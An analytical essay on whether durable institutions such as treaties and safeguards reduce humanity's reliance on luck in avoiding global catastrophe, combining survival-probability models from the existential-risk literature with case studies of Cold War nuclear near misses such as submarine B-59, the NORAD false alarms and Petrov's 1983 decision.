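# Do lasting institutions reduce reliance on luck in managing global catastrophic risks?

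## What relying on luck means and what institutions might change

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do serious harm worldwide, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a large asteroid impact. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Estimates of the likelihood of such events vary widely with the scenario. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) cites an earlier report whose figures range from 0.00003% to 5% for different routes to an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

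Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been near misses, episodes that could have led to catastrophe, and people disagree about why they ended well. Weiner (2023) describes two readings. In the first, people stay calm, technical safeguards work and leaders choose not to launch, so the remaining problems are rare exceptions that countries must tolerate for the sake of deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate). In the second, it was a coincidence that no accident or misunderstanding led to nuclear use. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has drawn on both. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Tenth Review Conference of the Parties* (2022), a speech to members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, he said that "commitment, judgment and luck" had helped the world avoid nuclear conflict, and then warned: "We have been extraordinarily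 lucky so far. But luck is not a strategy."

The usual alternative to relying on luck is an institution, meaning a lasting set of rules and any organisation that carries them out, such as a treaty, an inspectorate or a safety regulator. Whether institutions could replace luck depends partly on what "luck" means.

### What makes an escape lucky

A driver who runs a red light can reach the other side unharmed for different reasons. In fast, heavy traffic, the escape is improbable. On an empty road at three in the morning it is almost certain, but the driver did not look and did nothing to keep other cars away. In a third case, a lorry is crossing and its automatic brakes stop it just short. The driver did no more to earn this escape than the other two, but an engineer had foreseen the situation and designed the brakes for it. The brakes give a reason to expect the same result the next time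 a lorry is crossing, whereas a safe crossing on an empty road gives no reason to expect another once the morning traffic starts.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an outcome lucky. Broncano-Berrocal's *Luck as Risk* compares three answers: that the outcome was improbable, that it could easily have gone otherwise, and that it was beyond the control of the person concerned. It concludes that luck is a matter of lacking control. In one test case, workers will lose their jobs if a hostile takeover of their firm succeeds, and the legal complaint that should have stopped the bid has gone wrong in transmission. Just before the deal closes, a rival company that knows nothing of the bid releases a scandal about the bidder, on a date it chose a year earlier, and the bidder goes bankrupt. The rival's determination made this nearly certain, but the workers were still lucky because nobody trying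 to protect them had anything to do with it.

That answer has its own difficulty, because it leaves out the odds. Someone who plays Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded has no more control over the outcome than someone who plays with one loaded, but is luckier to survive. It seems better to track the odds and the degree of control separately. The odds are the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. Reliance on luck is the extent to which a catastrophe failed to happen because of factors that nobody controlled or planned for. A world could have a low hazard rate because of luck, like the driver on the empty road.

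The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, applies the idea of missing control to nuclear weapons as part of an argument about the limits of control and knowledge. Roughly, nuclear luck is at work when an unwanted nuclear explosion fails to happen for reasons other than the decisions and safeguards meant to prevent it. According to Weiner, Pelopidas concludes that deterrence has so far failed safe because of luck rather than wise or rational choices. Officials said similar things long before scholars did. Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, lists several of them, including the last commander of the US Strategic Air Command and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, who accepted the idea only late in life.

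Kalanyos defines luck slightly differently, as the gap in risk management. A danger gets past the safety system that should have caught it, and something outside the system's calculations keeps it from growing. Both definitions allow for mixed cases, such as when an officer's training and a coincidence together prevent a disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Kalanyos discusses, accepts that luck played a part in the Cuban crisis but does not want to overstate it, because many other factors shaped the outcome. That caution seems right, since reliance on luck comes in degrees and a single near miss rarely shows how much luck was involved.

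Control also does not require constant action. A vigilant pilot using autopilot watches the aircraft without steering it, and can take over. Broncano-Berrocal calls this tracking control, as opposed to the effective control of someone who acts on a thing directly. Much of international governance relies on this kind of watching. Verification, the use of inspection or monitoring to check that parties keep an agreement, gives a state something like tracking control over a rival's weapons programme, but only if somebody is in a position to act on what the inspectors find.

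### The junction and its limits as a model

When drivers run red lights at a junction, the authorities could install cameras and issue fines, or they could rebuild the junction as a roundabout. Wen Hu explains in *Roundabouts*, a guide from the American road-safety institute IIHS, that the tight circle forces drivers to slow down and that the most severe kinds of junction crash, such as head-on and right-angle collisions, become unlikely. The Texas Department of Transportation adds in its *Roundabouts Overview* that slower traffic gives drivers more time to decide, that vehicles' paths conflict at fewer points, and that a roundabout keeps working when the power goes out. Fewer mistakes are fatal at a roundabout, even though drivers there are as careless as anywhere else.

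Chance still plays a part in safer systems. According to US Federal Highway Administration figures reported by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026), roundabouts reduce fatal and injury crashes by 78% compared with junctions that have traffic lights. For every hundred such crashes at junctions with lights, about 22 would still happen at roundabouts, and bad luck would still help decide who was in them.

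Comparing international institutions to a roundabout makes them look better than they are, for two reasons. First, a roundabout's kerb slows drivers down without any enforcement, whereas a treaty is more like a traffic light, which works only as long as drivers obey it and somebody keeps the power on. Second, no driver gains from a dangerous junction, but part of nuclear strategy depends on danger. The economist Thomas Schelling described brinkmanship as letting a situation get "somewhat out of hand", so that the other side comes to fear a war that neither government has chosen, and backs down. A government that relies on such threats has a reason to leave some of the risk uncontrolled, and it may resist an institution that would remove it.

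### Where governance can act

Governance can lower the number of dangerous moments, the odds that each one escalates, and the damage if one does. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has ten serious nuclear alarms in a decade and that each has a 1% chance of ending in war. The chance of war is then a little under 10%. If better warning systems halved the number of alarms, and a reliable hotline between rival governments halved the odds of escalation, the chance would fall to about 2.5%. Smaller arsenals would limit the deaths if war still broke out. Even with all these measures, some risk would remain, so avoiding war would still depend partly on luck.

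Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide defences a little differently, into three layers, because their subject is extinction. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or blocking a long-term recovery. (For nuclear war, avoiding an alarm and defusing one would both count as prevention.) A disaster has to get through every layer to end humanity, so the chance of extinction is the product of each layer's chance of failure, and halving any one of these halves the chance of extinction. That is one reason to follow their advice, which is usually to invest in all three layers.

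What an institution must do also depends on where the danger comes from. Natural risks such as asteroids call for research and detection. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define an accident risk as one in which a fairly small number of people could trigger a disaster that they foresaw as possible but did not intend. Fail-safe design and general safety rules help with that. Coordination is the problem when very large numbers of people knowingly do damage that all would be better off stopping, as with some causes of climate change and in many wars. The argument for international institutions is most direct in these cases, but each party is also tempted to leave the work to the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish designing a good policy from getting anyone to carry it out. They treat bad global governance as a risk factor, one that would not kill everybody by itself but would weaken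 the defences against other dangers.

### Does it work, does it last, and what could it make worse?

An institution reduces reliance on luck only if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe or the harm that would follow. Its effectiveness is how much it changes behaviour or risk compared with what would have happened without it. Engineers can estimate this for a road junction by counting crashes before and after a change, but there is no such count for nuclear war. The cryptographer Martin Hellman compares the nuclear age to repeated tosses of a weighted coin that has landed on tails, meaning no war, sixty-six times in a row. The run is weak evidence about the weighting, since even a coin with a 1% chance of heads would produce it about half the time. Hellman suggests looking at how the coin fell, since it would be evidence of danger if it sometimes teetered on its edge, as in the 1962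 Cuban missile crisis, and evidence of safety if it dropped straight onto tails every time.

Some scholars doubt that this can yield a usable number. In *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, an OUPblog summary of their 2024 article, Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland argue that a meaningful analysis of nuclear risk needs more knowledge and foresight than anyone can have in such a secretive field, where a single error could be disastrous. They add that people have invoked risk reduction to support deep cuts to arsenals as well as new weapons and renewed nuclear testing, and that unmeasurable risks cannot settle the dispute. Their objection is strong against anyone who claims to know the total risk, but weaker against particular safeguards. Pelopidas and Egeland accept that electronic locks on warheads or crisis communication systems may well reduce risk, and one can have good grounds for thinking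 that a lock makes an unauthorised launch harder without knowing how likely nuclear war is.

Durability is how long an institution stays in force and keeps doing its work. A treaty may remain legally binding after governments have begun to ignore it. Durability matters because small yearly risks add up. Stanford's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the example of a 0.1% chance of nuclear war each year, which comes to roughly 1% over ten years and roughly 10% over a hundred. A safeguard that halves the yearly risk for a decade and then lapses therefore does little to reduce the risk over the century. Matthew Rendall, another of the scholars whom Kalanyos reviews, argues that deterrence may hold in the short and medium term, but that some accident or miscalculation will eventually defeat it and a later generation will suffer the consequences.

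The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term existential security for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Reaching it may be more feasible if the time of perils hypothesis is right. Under this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Recent events are not encouraging about whether safeguards will last. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on the two countries to negotiate a successor. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for nuclear disarmament efforts* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that safeguards built over decades were breaking down just when the world most needed them.

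An institution may also create danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect that blaming people for creating catastrophic risks would improve prevention, but they warn that the prospect of blame also gives people a motive to conceal what they have done, which can make the risk worse. A government that trusts its safeguards too much may also take chances it would otherwise avoid, and a complaint on OUPblog is that leading advocates of risk reduction have placed too much faith in leaders' ability to keep control in difficult situations. The most ambitious proposals call for a world system of governance, with or without a world state, in which global institutions would be able to settle disputes between states, build trust and reduce rivalry between great powers. The larger worry is that institutions strong enough to restrain the great powers would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled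 them.

No single kind of evidence answers all of this. Mathematical models can show how much a given cut in the hazard rate is worth and how long it has to last, and laboratory experiments can show when people will pay to prevent a shared loss. Near-miss records and studies of organisations show how safeguards perform under strain, but they are subject to survivorship bias, because only people who escaped a catastrophe can study the record. Statistics and case histories help show how long treaties have lasted and whether they changed how states acted. Expert forecasts and institutional designs deal mostly with untried arrangements.

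## Mathematical models of risk and lasting protection

To get through a century, humanity has to get through every year of it, so the chance of surviving several periods is a product. Write p₁ for the chance of catastrophe in the first period, p₂ for the chance in the second period if nothing went wrong in the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n periods is then

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

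If the risk per century, p, never changes, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad (2022) quotes this figure in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, alongside a median estimate of 19% for human extinction from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. If, for illustration, every century carried a risk of one in six, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 years would be roughly one in 9,000.

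### How fast risk has to fall

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asks what it would take for anything to last forever, whether a species, a civilisation or the data on a hard drive. With a constant yearly risk, however small, the chance of surviving shrinks towards zero. To prevent this, the risk has to fall fast enough over time.

For small risks, 1 − p is very close to e⁻ᵖ (where e is about 2.718), so the product above is close to e raised to minus the sum of all the risks. If the risks add up to 0.1, the chance of surviving all of them is about 90%. If they add up to 1, it is about 37%. Indefinite survival has a chance above zero only if the sum stays finite.

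Two sequences that both start at 1% per century show the difference. In the first, an example of Ord's, the risk drops by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%. These risks add up to 10%, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is a little over 90%. In the second, the risk is one in 100, then one in 101, then one in 102. This also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit. The chance of survival falls to a half after 99 centuries and to about 1% after 9,900. Eubanks converts sequences like Ord's into "years at risk", the time at the starting level of risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. Ord's example comes to about ten centuries.

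This is the reasoning behind existential security. Ord suggests that humanity accept some risk but treat it as a fixed budget to spread over its whole future, bringing this century's risk down to a very low level and then reducing it further in later centuries. These further reductions may not require ever greater effort, because an institution built once can keep lowering risk for centuries if it survives. The requirement is also looser over a finite period. A constant risk of 0.001% a year adds up to only about 1% over a thousand years.

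### When an institution lapses

Real institutions come and go, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the gaps raise the risk. As an invented example, suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1% without an institution and 0.1% with one. The institution lasts 50 years on average before it collapses, and governments then take 10 years to rebuild it. It is in place for 50 years out of every 60, or 5/6 of the time, so the average yearly risk is 5/6 × 0.1% + 1/6 × 1%, which is 0.25%. If rebuilding takes 50 years instead, the institution is in place half the time and the average yearly risk is 0.55%.

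| Illustrative case | Share of time in place | Average yearly risk | Approximate chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | none | 1% | 37% |
| Lasts 50 years, takes 50 to rebuild | 1/2 | 0.55% | 58% |
| Lasts 50 years, takes 10 to rebuild | 5/6 | 0.25% | 78% |
| Permanent institution | all | 0.1% | 90% |

In the 10-year case, two thirds of the risk falls in the gaps between institutions, although they take up only a sixth of the time. Halving the rebuilding time to five years would raise the chance of surviving the century from 78% to about 83%. Doubling the institution's life to 100 years would have the same effect, because the result depends only on the ratio of rebuilding time to lifespan. Eliminating the risk while the institution lasts would raise the chance only slightly more, to about 85%, so with these numbers, replacing a treaty in half the time would help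 nearly as much as making it flawless.

The percentages in the table are simplified because they apply the long-run average to every year, but the risk also depends on whether the institution is in place at the start. In the slow-rebuilding case, if collapse and rebuilding each happen at random at a constant rate, a century that begins with the institution in place has about a 66% chance of passing safely, compared with about 53% for one that begins without it. The 50-year lifetime is also an assumption, and replacing it with a measured value would require records of actual treaties and organisations.

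Permanence would not be enough for existential security either. With the permanent institution, risk stays at 0.1% a year, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37%, the same as for a single century with no institution. Holding risk at a fixed level gives people more time, but to achieve existential security, the institution has to keep improving or people have to use that time to make the world safer in other ways.

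### When more people can cause a catastrophe

Rather than staying the same, the underlying danger could grow as powerful technology spreads, even if nobody becomes more reckless. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models this with two numbers. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end technical civilisation, and P is each one's yearly chance of doing so, deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, and E and P stay constant, the chance that civilisation lasts y years is (1 − P)ᴱʸ. The median lifetime, by which half of such civilisations would have ended, is about 0.7/(E × P).

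For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each leader's chance of ending it must then be no more than about 0.035% a year. Biotechnology could give far more people this power. Searching PubMed, a database of biomedical research, Sotos found more than 1.5 million names on papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. These people have relevant skills, but most could not engineer an organism today, let alone make and spread one that could end civilisation. If a new technique gave 10,000 people that power, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of using it, civilisation's median lifetime would be about 700 years, and the risk of its ending would reach 1% within about a decade. With a million such people,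 keeping the risk to 1% over ten years would require a yearly chance below one in a billion for each person, which Sotos thinks may be impossible given human nature. If E grows by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600 years falls to about 190.

Because E and P appear only as a product, halving the number of people with access reduces the risk as much as halving the chance that each of them causes a disaster. When people differ, the total risk depends on the sum of their individual risks. If ten of 10,000 people with access each have a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of causing a disaster, and the rest each have a chance of one in 100 million, denying access to those ten would remove about nine tenths of the total risk. Excluding a tenth of the group at random would usually remove much less. This favours licensing and screening over general cuts in access, if the authorities can identify the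 dangerous people and no country offers them a way around the rules.

Defences such as vaccines also reduce E, because an attack they can stop no longer gives anyone the means to end civilisation. Sotos is cautious about relying on them because somebody has to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop a remedy and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold, and the next attack may need a different remedy. Sotos does not know whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could bring P to zero, and an institution with that power would itself be dangerous.

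The model fits large numbers of scattered individuals better than it fits governments. Two nuclear-armed leaders do not act independently, because a threat or false alarm on one side changes what the other is likely to do. A hotline between them might therefore reduce the risk substantially without changing who has the weapons.

### What a temporary cut in risk is worth

Under Sotos's model, risk could rise for a long time. The time of perils hypothesis is more hopeful. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and that some learn to set limits in time and survive, while others perish. Thorstad argues that much of the case for treating existential risk as an overwhelming priority depends on something like this hypothesis being true.

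He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, or four centuries' worth if the risk is 20% and nearly a thousand centuries' worth if it is 0.1%. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting both this century and the expected future after it. The benefit of the cut is therefore f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to prevent, but the future that is saved will probably not last long.

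*High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's revised version of the paper, applies this to hypothetical international institutions that last several centuries and eliminate existential risk while they exist. In the simple model, eliminating risk for N centuries is worth N centuries of human existence. Cutting risk by 90% in every future century would be worth 45 centuries if the risk started at 20% per century. These benefits are large by ordinary standards but far smaller than the astronomical values some philosophers have claimed.

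If risk later falls to a very low level, the result changes, because surviving the dangerous period then makes a long future possible. The table gives Thorstad's figures, in centuries' worth of value, for a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century after the time of perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
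| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

In these models, reducing risk has large value only when the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to put great effort into staying alive, since a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die within the year, even after surviving the first day.

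Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a steep fall in risk. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds that neither Sagan nor Ord explains in much detail how this would happen or why it would cut risk so far. More patient political systems might help, though voters may reject a government much more patient than they are. He also doesn't expect settling other planets to reduce risk much, at least soon. It would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts total natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century, and an engineered disease could travel between planets with people. Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils.

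His treatment of international unity is less convincing. He argues that a country with 5% of the world's population has reason to care about that 5%, so merging all countries into one actor could make existential risk at most twenty times as important to that actor as it is to the country. He counts only how much a government would care about the risk, but greater unity might also reduce the risk by settling disputes that lead to wars and arms races. Whether world governance could end the time of perils is a separate question.

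Institutions may still be a good investment. Thorstad allows that some safeguards may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives a rough sense of how much spending that benefit could justify. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger fell within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it could make sense, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk alone is justified, even with no weight on future generations.

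### Can a richer world buy its way to safety?

Economists have offered a more detailed reason to expect risk to fall. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) models an economy with one sector that makes consumer goods and another that makes safety goods, such as pollution controls, laboratory protections and nuclear non-proliferation treaties. The hazard rate is proportional to Cᵃ/Hᵇ, where C is total consumption, H is total safety output, and the exponents a and b set how strongly each affects the risk.

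If society always puts the same share of its workers and scientists into safety, risk falls towards zero when the exponent b is larger than a, stays positive when they are equal, and grows without limit when a is larger. But as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes more valuable by comparison, so they shift effort towards safety, even if they care little about the distant future. When a is moderately larger than b, this shift can make risk rise for a while and later fall, as in the "environmental Kuznets curve" that some economists have proposed for pollution. If a is much larger and research yields less and less, no amount of effort prevents an eventual catastrophe.

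Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main objections. First, the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas he thinks the worst risks come from new technology. Second, safety research can add to the danger. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. In a later paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model so that advancing technology raises the risk directly, unless society gives up some consumption to limit it. They believe this version withstands his criticism. The risk can still rise and then fall, and the chance of long-term survival is above zero as long as the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

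In their main simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today, peaks roughly 25 years from now, and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. With the inputs they chose, their formulas imply that the risk eventually halves only about every 170 years. The formulas also imply that within a century of the peak, people are giving up more than two thirds of what they could consume, though consumption keeps growing. Some of this sacrifice could take the form of bans on dangerous production methods. So the optimistic path still needs regulation that gets stricter for centuries, and someone to keep enforcing it.

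Thorstad's second objection is harder to answer. The result depends on society choosing the best possible policy, but safety benefits every country, so each would rather let others pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their conclusions. In one of their examples, safeguards improve on a fixed timetable while technology makes the world more dangerous, and speeding up the technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise cautions that a lack of coordination could stop risk from falling. Growth may make countries more willing to pay for safety, but it does not get them to agree on who pays, which is the problem international institutions are supposed to solve.

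What those institutions should control depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from weapons and techniques that already exist, freezing technology would keep the risk at its present level and make a catastrophe certain eventually. But if it comes from introducing new technologies, a complete freeze is safest. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that, once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

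### Assumed inputs and linked risks

The precision of these results can mislead, because the inputs are mostly assumptions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk at 0.1% a year to match a commonly cited figure, and chose some other values partly to make their graph clear, so the 65% is not a forecast. Nobody has measured Sotos's P. The example of the lapsing institution assumes that the institution cuts risk from 1% to 0.1%, so it is not evidence that a real treaty would work. The models are more useful for comparisons, such as whether faster rebuilding matters more than stricter rules.

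Another problem is that risks may be correlated. Eubanks gives the example of somebody who keeps data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year. If the owner adds one drive a year, replaces those that fail, and the failures are independent, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if there is any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys every drive at once, the chance of lasting forever is zero, however many copies there are.

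Backup institutions have the same weakness, since one breakdown in relations could end them all. Suppose the world had two institutions like the one in the 10-year example, and either could hold the yearly risk at 0.1% by itself. If they lapsed independently, both would be missing at once only 1/36 of the time, and the chance of surviving a century would rise from 78% to about 88%. If the same breakdown always ended both, the second would add nothing. Such a breakdown may also make war more likely while the safeguards are gone. With a single institution, raising the yearly risk in the gaps from 1% to 2% would lower the chance of surviving a century from 78% to about 66%.

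Uncertainty about the risk also makes the years statistically dependent. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is 1%, but the chance of surviving a century is about 57%, rather than the 37% that a known yearly risk of 1% would give, because in half of the cases there is no danger. After a century without a catastrophe, somebody who started from these odds should put the chance that the risk is zero at about 88% and lower their estimate of the yearly risk from 1% to about 0.23%, even if nobody had done anything to make the world safer.

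## Records of nuclear near misses

Nuclear near misses are incidents that could have led to nuclear war but didn't. Each one shows how close events came to war, what stopped them, and whether anyone had planned for that. Scholars who have studied the same incidents disagree about how much luck was involved, and estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war differ by a factor of thousands.

### The Chatham House cases

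The best-known collection is *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), published by Chatham House, a research institute in London. It draws on declassified documents, testimony and interviews to describe 13 cases between October 1962 and October 2002. It covers episodes in which somebody contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. It therefore excludes accidents with the weapons themselves, such as bombs falling from aircraft. It also excludes the Berlin crisis of 1961, because Lewis and colleagues thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven the escalation. Four of the 13 cases date from October and November 1962. The triggers range from a faulty computer chip to the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, when the plotters took President Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase from him for about three days.

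The cases were not all equally close. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, according to a government adviser's aide, the Israeli defence minister asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and she refused. That was several steps short of a launch. In the British case from 1962, bombers and missiles were on high alert, but there was no false warning of an attack. The total of 13 counts these cases the same as one in which a submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, so it is a poor measure of how often the world came close to war. And because Lewis and colleagues picked episodes that seemed close, their list doesn't measure how many tense moments never came near to war.

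Most of the near misses happened when relations were already bad, and tension could remove safeguards when they were most likely to matter. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane on a flight to the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it, and the US Air Force sent two fighters from Alaska to escort it home. Because US forces were on alert, those fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of the usual conventional ones. According to Scott Sagan's study of nuclear command organisations, the only remaining control on the missiles was each pilot's discipline.

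Information also failed to reach the people who needed it, including heads of government. In 1999, while India and Pakistan were fighting in Kashmir's Kargil region, President Clinton asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, whether he knew that his own army had begun preparing its nuclear missiles. Sharif later said he had not known. Clinton persuaded him to withdraw his forces. Lewis and colleagues conclude that India and Pakistan have relied heavily on outside mediators. A direct line between the two governments, like the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, is of limited use if a prime minister does not know what his own forces are doing.

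Individuals prevented escalation several times, often by ignoring procedure, which is the finding most relevant to luck. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the risk of inadvertent use was higher than people had generally thought, though they doubt anyone will ever be able to quantify it exactly. Four of their episodes, told in more detail, show that safeguards, judgement and chance can combine in very different ways.

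### Submarine B-59, October 1962

In early October 1962, the Soviet navy sent four submarines armed with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba. American ships enforcing the blockade dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to make a submarine surface. The US government had told the Soviet government it would do this, but nobody told the submarine commanders.

On B-59, Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach Moscow by radio and thought war might already have begun. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled him shouting "We're going to blast them now!" and adding that they would die but not disgrace the navy. Another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders, and the submarine surfaced.

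The advance notice was a designed safeguard that failed, and the rules for firing were a second safeguard. According to another of the captains, the standing orders allowed a nuclear torpedo only if depth charges ruptured the hull, if the submarine came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. None of these conditions seems to have applied to B-59. Firing on B-59 also required three senior officers to agree, whereas on the other three submarines the captain and the political officer could decide together. This rule gave Arkhipov a chance to object but did not ensure that he would. His judgement was decisive, perhaps with help from the deputy political officer, whom Orlov also credited. Arkhipov and this captain were on the same submarine by chance.

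The story became public only in 2002 and rests heavily on Orlov's memory, and it is hard to tell whether Savitsky had decided to fire or was only having an outburst. On a second submarine, B-130, the captain ordered his crew to ready torpedoes mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for hesitating. An order to prepare a weapon therefore does not prove an intention to fire it, though Savitsky may have been more serious than B-130's captain.

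### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, staff at NORAD, the North American command that watches for air and missile attacks, accidentally fed an exercise tape simulating a Soviet nuclear attack into the live warning system. Senator Charles Percy, who was at the headquarters, said the panic lasted about six minutes. NORAD then checked a separate set of radars, which showed no attack.

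NORAD tightened its rules in 1980 on how much evidence it needed before treating a warning as real, but another false alarm, with a different cause, still occurred on 3 June. In the middle of the night, General William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. He called again to confirm the attack and corrected the number to 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski was due to tell the president, Odom called a third time to say that no other warning system had detected any missiles. Investigators traced the fault to a computer chip.

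The details are less certain than the outcome. Lewis and colleagues place the calls to Brzezinski in June 1980 in their narrative, but link them to the 1979 alarm in their discussion of findings. People also drew opposite lessons from how the 1979 alarm ended. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained that neither Carter nor his defence secretary had heard about it at the time, and that the world could therefore be on the edge of disaster without the president knowing. But staff had disproved the alarm in six minutes, so they had little reason to wake the president.

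These are the best examples of a designed safeguard working. Engineers had given NORAD more than one way of detecting missiles, and a false signal in one did not appear in the others. Brzezinski's judgement mattered less, since he was preparing to pass the warning on when the correction came. The timing was also lucky, because neither alarm came during a direct confrontation like that of October 1962, when officials would have been more likely to believe it, and the second correction came with about a minute to spare.

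### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Relations were much worse in September 1983. At the start of the month, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The airliner had entered Soviet airspace, which Kalanyos attributes to a navigational error. Just over three weeks later, shortly after midnight, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles.

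The officer in charge was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was covering another supervisor's shift. Procedure required him to report an attack at once, because his superiors would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov doubted the warning because Soviet planners expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and the system had not picked up any exhaust trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited another 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches.

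In this case the warning technology failed, and following procedure would have passed the false alarm up to the high command. The designers had put a person between the satellite and the high command, but they expected that person mainly to relay the alarm. Petrov used his judgement instead, and his scientific training probably helped. He was on duty by chance, and Weiner's *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* quotes him as saying, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night."

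How lucky it was that Petrov was on duty depends on what another officer, and that officer's superiors, would have done. Weiner thinks someone else would probably have reported an attack and started a nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues are more cautious, noting that somebody higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. Their view seems safer, because a report from Petrov's station would have been one step towards a launch, and the leaders who received it would also have had reason to wonder why the United States had sent only five missiles. A senior Soviet command-and-control officer also said that such alarms were frequent. If so, officers may have learned to distrust the system, which would have made a mistaken launch less likely but the system less useful in a real attack.

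### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. The Norwegian government had written to Russia and other neighbours five weeks earlier, giving a range of dates and the expected landing area. The message apparently never reached the operators of the Russian radar that detected the rocket. On their screens it looked like a Trident, a missile that American submarines carry.

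A single missile made little sense as an all-out attack, but Russian officers could not rule out a high-altitude explosion meant to disable their radars before a larger strike. Within minutes, President Boris Yeltsin had the nuclear briefcase in front of him. He and General Mikhail Kolesnikov, who had a second briefcase, tracked the rocket and discussed it by telephone for several minutes, until they could see that it would land outside Russia.

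As on B-59, the advance notice failed. The rest of the system worked roughly as designed, since the radar tracked a real object accurately and the leaders received the information in time to use it. Yeltsin and Kolesnikov deserve some credit for waiting, although there is no evidence that either was close to ordering a launch. They were lucky that the rocket flew as planned and that Russia and the United States were not in a crisis. Chatham House also discusses Yeltsin among heads of state whose drinking caused concern, so others could not assume he would be sober on a particular morning.

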